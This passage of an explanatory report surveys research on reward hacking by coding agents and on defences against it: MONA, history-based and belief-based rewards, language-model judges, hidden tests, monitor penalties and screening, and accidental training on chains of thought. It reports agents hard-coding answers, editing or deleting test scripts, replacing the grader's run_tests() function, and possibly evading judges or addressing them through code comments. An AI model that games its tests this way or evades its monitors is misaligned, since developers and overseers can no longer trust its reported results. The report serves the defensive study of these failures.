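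### What short horizons cost

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less observed reward than one trained on the whole task. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks and some from good strategies that the overseer didn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo as an example of such a strategy. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. A coding agent might similarly lose credit for reorganising code in a way that makes a difficult fix possible 20 commands later.

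The loss depends on the overseer. If the approval equals the value of each next state under an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. These results assume perfect optimisation and exact values. They show that MONA can do more than imitate its overseer, but they do not show how much of ordinary training's progress on long coding tasks it would keep.

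Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did great harm, and advised them to improve monitoring first. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that assumption harder to rely on.

### Learning the approval

In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a solved version of the game. Heath replaced the solved game with simple classifiers that learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack. The reward was the difference between the two predictions.

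The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath attributes the gap to too little training. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original ones took about a million, and most settings had only one seed. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers.

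Heath took the figures comparing ordinary training with MONA from the original data instead of repeating the full PPO runs, so that comparison is not an independent replication either. The follow-up also leaves out the experiment in which the model writes its own tests.

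## Judging the full record of the agent's work

Saving a copy of the grader doesn't stop the agent from falsifying the information the grader reads. To address this input tampering, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider basing the reward either on everything the agent has done and observed or on what the agent believes about the world.

In coding, the practical counterpart of the history-based remedy is a judge, usually a language model, that reads the rollout and the changed files as well as the test result. The belief-based remedy has no working counterpart yet.

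### Rewards that depend on the whole history

In the second rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, but only by walking to a particular tile. A reward function based only on the latest view can't distinguish the fake diamonds from real ones, but one based on the full history can detect the agent's moves to that tile.

Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. Call the policy π. Because π picks exactly one action for each possible history, a program with the record can check every action the agent took:

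reward at time t = 1 if every action so far is the one π would have chosen, and 0 otherwise

The agent can earn the full reward only by following π, which performs the task. In the gridworld, an agent following π moves up one step, then right, and stops. If the agent goes to the fake-diamond tile instead, it loses all later reward, however many diamonds it then sees.

The claim establishes only that such a function exists. For the date-parsing task, it would pay for one exact sequence of commands, and anyone who could write down that sequence would have no need for the agent. A useful reward function has to accept any honest repair and withhold payment for tampering:

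reward = 1 if the ten tests pass and the record shows no forbidden change, and 0 otherwise

A simple program can detect some tampering by comparing the test files with the originals, but it would miss changes made in memory. The record contains the code that makes such changes, but someone has to read that code and work out what it does.

In the formal model, the agent can falsify its observations but not the record of its actions. A coding team therefore has to log the agent's commands somewhere the agent can't write. The team also has to protect the judge and its instructions, because a history-based reward function can't withhold reward once the agent has replaced it. The agent can still try to influence a language-model judge through the code it submits, for example with a comment addressed to the judge. Gabor and colleagues note that hidden tests are less vulnerable to this.

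### Judges, hidden tests and file checks compared

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect cheating. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a directory that held the problem, a solution template, the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit all four files. The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

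Cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of them and Claude Code in 2.1%, and Gemini edited the test script in 0.7%. On the nine problems with faulty tests, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two.

The results contain 14 confirmed hacks across both sets of problems. The hidden tests flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They flagged seven of the hacks, three heuristic solutions, and four honest solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case. Of the other seven hacks, four passed every test and three failed the visible tests. The check for changed test files found one hack (Gemini's edit) and five cases in which Gemini had deleted the test script after finishing.

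The language-model judge read only the problem statement and the final solution. On sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, and two other models made no errors. On problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two hacks. It had not seen the tests, so code written to match a wrong expected answer could look like an honest mistake. It also could not have noticed an edit to the test script. Both gaps are reasons to show a judge the tests and the full rollout.

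Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge was highly effective and that hidden tests added little. Their evidence is limited to about a dozen hacks in 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. People mainly reviewed submissions that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would usually have been counted as honest.

Contest problems are also short, and judges did substantially worse on the larger SWE-bench projects in ImpossibleBench. On METR's more complex tasks, a monitor missed 16.7% of GPT-5's hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs, so these rates imply that the monitor flagged about 35 honest runs and 15 hacks. An evaluator can review 50 flagged runs by hand, but a training program that acted on every flag would withhold reward from more honest runs than hacks.

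### Training against a monitor

*Steering RL Training* describes experiments in which a monitor's verdicts affected training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 LeetCode programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that a solution could define its own run_tests() and replace the grader's version. Replacing the function this way is reward function tampering by code that runs inside the grader.

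Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, this is roughly one attempt every four steps. Without any protection, the model learned to hack in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in 79% of their answers to test problems. Some replacement functions did nothing, while others checked a few hard-coded cases or printed results without comparing them with anything.

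The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor: a penalty, which subtracts the reward for a correct solution from the score of any answer the monitor flags, and screening, which removes the flagged answer from the update. Suppose a group contains six honest failures, one test edit and one repair, and the monitor correctly flags the edit. The penalty gives the edit the same score as an honest failure and an advantage of −0.38, as a saved grader would. With screening, the edit has no direct effect on the update, and the repair gets an advantage of 2.45 among the seven remaining rollouts.

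The table shows the results for three monitors, with three training runs for each combination.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full set of correct tests | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations | About 80% | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | About 50% | Hacking largely prevented | Two runs learned to hack |

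Training with the perfect monitor shows that a penalty can stop hacking without making the model worse at coding. The monitor is impractical, though, because a team that can run the correct tests on every answer can use them as the grader. Models trained with this monitor solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. This could be luck, since both setups should give nearly the same reward for the same answer. The significance test compared results across test problems but did not account for variation between the three training runs.

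Some hacking remained after screening with the perfect monitor because the monitor did not flag correct solutions that also replaced run_tests(). These solutions still received reward, so the model kept replacing the function. A judge that treated every replacement as tampering would have flagged these solutions too.

An imperfect monitor can fail because the penalty is too small. The researchers also tested the perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed. In one of these runs, a correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for formatting. A hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average.

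To remove this advantage, the penalty must be at least the reward for passing divided by the share of hacks the monitor catches. Here that is 3/0.9, or about 3.33. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.10. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from each honest solution the monitor flags.

Screening can fail when the monitor flags too much. In one run, the judge eventually flagged nearly every answer, so the few hacks it missed made up almost everything the model learned from. The model's answers had also grown to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The model may have learned to evade the judge, but there were too few runs to establish this. The monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training in the runs that ended in hacking and changed much less in the others.

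Less accurate monitors also made the models worse at coding. Both ways of using the Haiku judge significantly reduced what the models learned. At equal accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than a penalty did. Inoculation prompting gave modest and highly variable protection, and the prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

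### When the judge is wrong

The probe was about 80% accurate and prevented hacking in all three penalty runs. The perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed was more accurate, but the agent still learned to hack in one of three penalty runs. So a judge's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much protection it gives.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor by studying a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and the policies covered 124,416 possible combinations. The program could check every combination to determine which features had decided the outcome. The researchers trained the model with flawed graders while the exact grader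 scored the same answers in the background.

Before training, they measured two properties of each flawed grader. The first, selection error, is the probability that the grader gives the worse of two answers the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. The second is whether the grader is optimistic, scoring answers above their true reward on average, or pessimistic, scoring them below it.

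One optimistic grader checked only whether the features an explanation cited were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite almost every feature, for example eight when three had mattered. The flawed grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

A grader that checked only whether the model had stated the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. It soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. Random errors did little harm at a rate of 5% per feature, but at 15% and 30% the model ended up worse than it began.

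For the same selection error, weighted by the share of updates that carried any signal, optimistic graders did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference remains uncertain. The grader that rewarded padding also did much less damage in the second implementation. The one run with a language-model judge, which was slightly pessimistic and had a selection error of 0.090, showed no measurable harm.

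A coding team could audit its judge in the same way, although the task here was not coding. For the date-parsing task, the team could prepare a plain repair, a repair with a useful new test, a function that hard-codes three dates, a set of rewritten tests and an honest failure. It would then count how often the judge preferred the worse of two submissions. A grader that runs whatever tests it finds gives the plain repair and the rewritten tests the same score, and that tie counts as half an error.

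The team would have to repeat the audit as the model changed. The Haiku judge in *Steering RL Training* identified hacks with 67% accuracy on held-out examples before training, but only about 50% during training.

If designers have to choose, Arunkumar and colleagues advise making the grader pessimistic. The Haiku judge was pessimistic in this sense, since it caught 85% to 95% of hacks and most of its errors were false alarms. It gave useful protection when its verdict was used as a penalty to lower the reward, but when it was used to screen rollouts out of training, two of the three runs learned to hack. A pessimistic judge is therefore safer for penalties than for screening.

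### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

The record of a rollout often includes the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it acts. Training against a monitor that reads the CoT can make the CoT less informative, because the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

OpenAI has shown that this can happen and has a policy against directly grading chains of thought in training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company did so by accident for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

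Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Reinforcement learning may do less harm when it doesn't target the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that training at the scale used at the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. A team can therefore show the commands, their output and the changed files to the judge that sets the reward, and show the reasoning only to a separate monitor whose verdicts don't affect training.

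### Rewards based on what the agent believes

An agent that rewrites its tests sees them pass, but it also knows that it rewrote them. If its reward depended on whether it believed its code worked, the passing tests would add little reward. Hibbard proposed this kind of reward in *Model-based Utility Functions* to stop agents from using Ring and Orseau's delusion box. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this to judging that his dogs are happy in the kitchen when he can't see or hear them.

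Let h be the history of actions and observations, and let s be the fact that the designers care about, such as whether the date function works. Hibbard's utility is then

u(h) = P(s is true | h) × u(true) + P(s is false | h) × u(false)

If u(true) is 1 and u(false) is 0, an agent that is 95% sure the function works after an honest repair has a utility of 0.95. If it rewrites the tests instead and is only 2% sure the function works, its utility is 0.02. The runner reports ten passes in both cases, so h has to include the agent's actions to distinguish them.

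The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't know how the model will represent s. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of images, to match to some structure in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching. He demonstrates the approach with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

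Further learning can also change how the model represents the same belief. Suppose the reward function reads the first of two numbers as the agent's confidence that the code works. If the agent is 90% sure, the numbers are (0.9, 0.1) and the reward is 0.9. If retraining reverses their order, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9) and earns 0.1, so the agent now gets more reward when it believes the code is broken.

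Claims 8 and 9 concern how an agent responds to this possibility. They assume that the reward function is fixed and that the agent's predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

- Claim 8: a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because a changed model could lead it to pursue something else later.
- Claim 9: a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model.

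The TI-ignoring agent therefore has no reason to delude itself. But this solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can still gain by reaching a belief that the function misinterprets.

The agent's beliefs also have to include the fact that matters. Training a model to predict its observations favors representing that fact only if some possible observation would reveal it. In the gridworld, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so remembering where the real one is helps it predict what it would then see. A coding model that only ever predicts the results of an editable test file has to represent what those tests accept, which can differ from what correct code does. To predict the function's output on new dates, it would have to represent how the function behaves.

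### Telling real passes from fake ones

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about the real outcome can be extracted from a language model. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. They trained models to predict measurements, then tried to turn those models into detectors of the real outcome.

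In one of their four datasets, each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a vault. Other code may remove the diamond, and three checks then inspect the vault. A program can remove the diamond and replace the functions the checks use, so that all three still indicate that the diamond is there. This resembles a submission that replaces its grader's functions.

The detectors could learn from a trusted set of simple programs, for which the checks always matched the truth, and from a larger untrusted set without true labels. One method trained a probe to recognise programs whose checks disagreed, because a partly successful attempt at tampering can cause such disagreement. The researchers then tested whether the probe could also identify programs that had fooled all three checks. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a real pass above a fake one, where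 0.5 is chance.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of ordinary functions with five to ten tests each, correctness was hard to predict even with the true labels, and no method closed much of the gap between the baselines and that probe.

The dataset of ordinary functions looks more like coding work, but its fake passes come from wrong functions that satisfy untouched tests. Under the formal definitions, these are bugs or gaming, so the poor result on this dataset is weak evidence about detecting altered tests. The models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Current coding models understand programs much better, so they may contain information that these models lacked.

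### Reading what a coding model believes

The probe in *Steering RL Training* is close to a belief-based reward, because it reads activations and its output affects training. But the researchers trained it on labelled hacks from models that had already learned to exploit loopholes. It therefore detects whether an answer resembles known hacks rather than whether the model believes its code is correct, and it might miss a new kind of hack.

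A belief-based reward would need a probe for correctness that stays accurate when broken code passes its tests. Like MCVL's reward model, the probe can't learn to distinguish correct code from code that only passes if it is trained on clean rollouts alone. A team could build examples with known labels by breaking working functions and rewriting their tests to match. It would still have to show that the probe worked on forms of tampering it hadn't thought to include.

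Training adds another difficulty because each update can change how the model represents its beliefs. Reading the activations of a frozen copy keeps the representation fixed, but the copy may not understand code written by a more capable later version. The later version could also learn to write code that the copy misreads. In one *Steering RL Training* run with a probe, later answers contained more superfluous and inaccurate comments, but the researchers could not establish that this was evasion.

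Even if the team could read the model's beliefs perfectly, it would still need to run tests, because a model that wrongly believed its code worked would get full reward.
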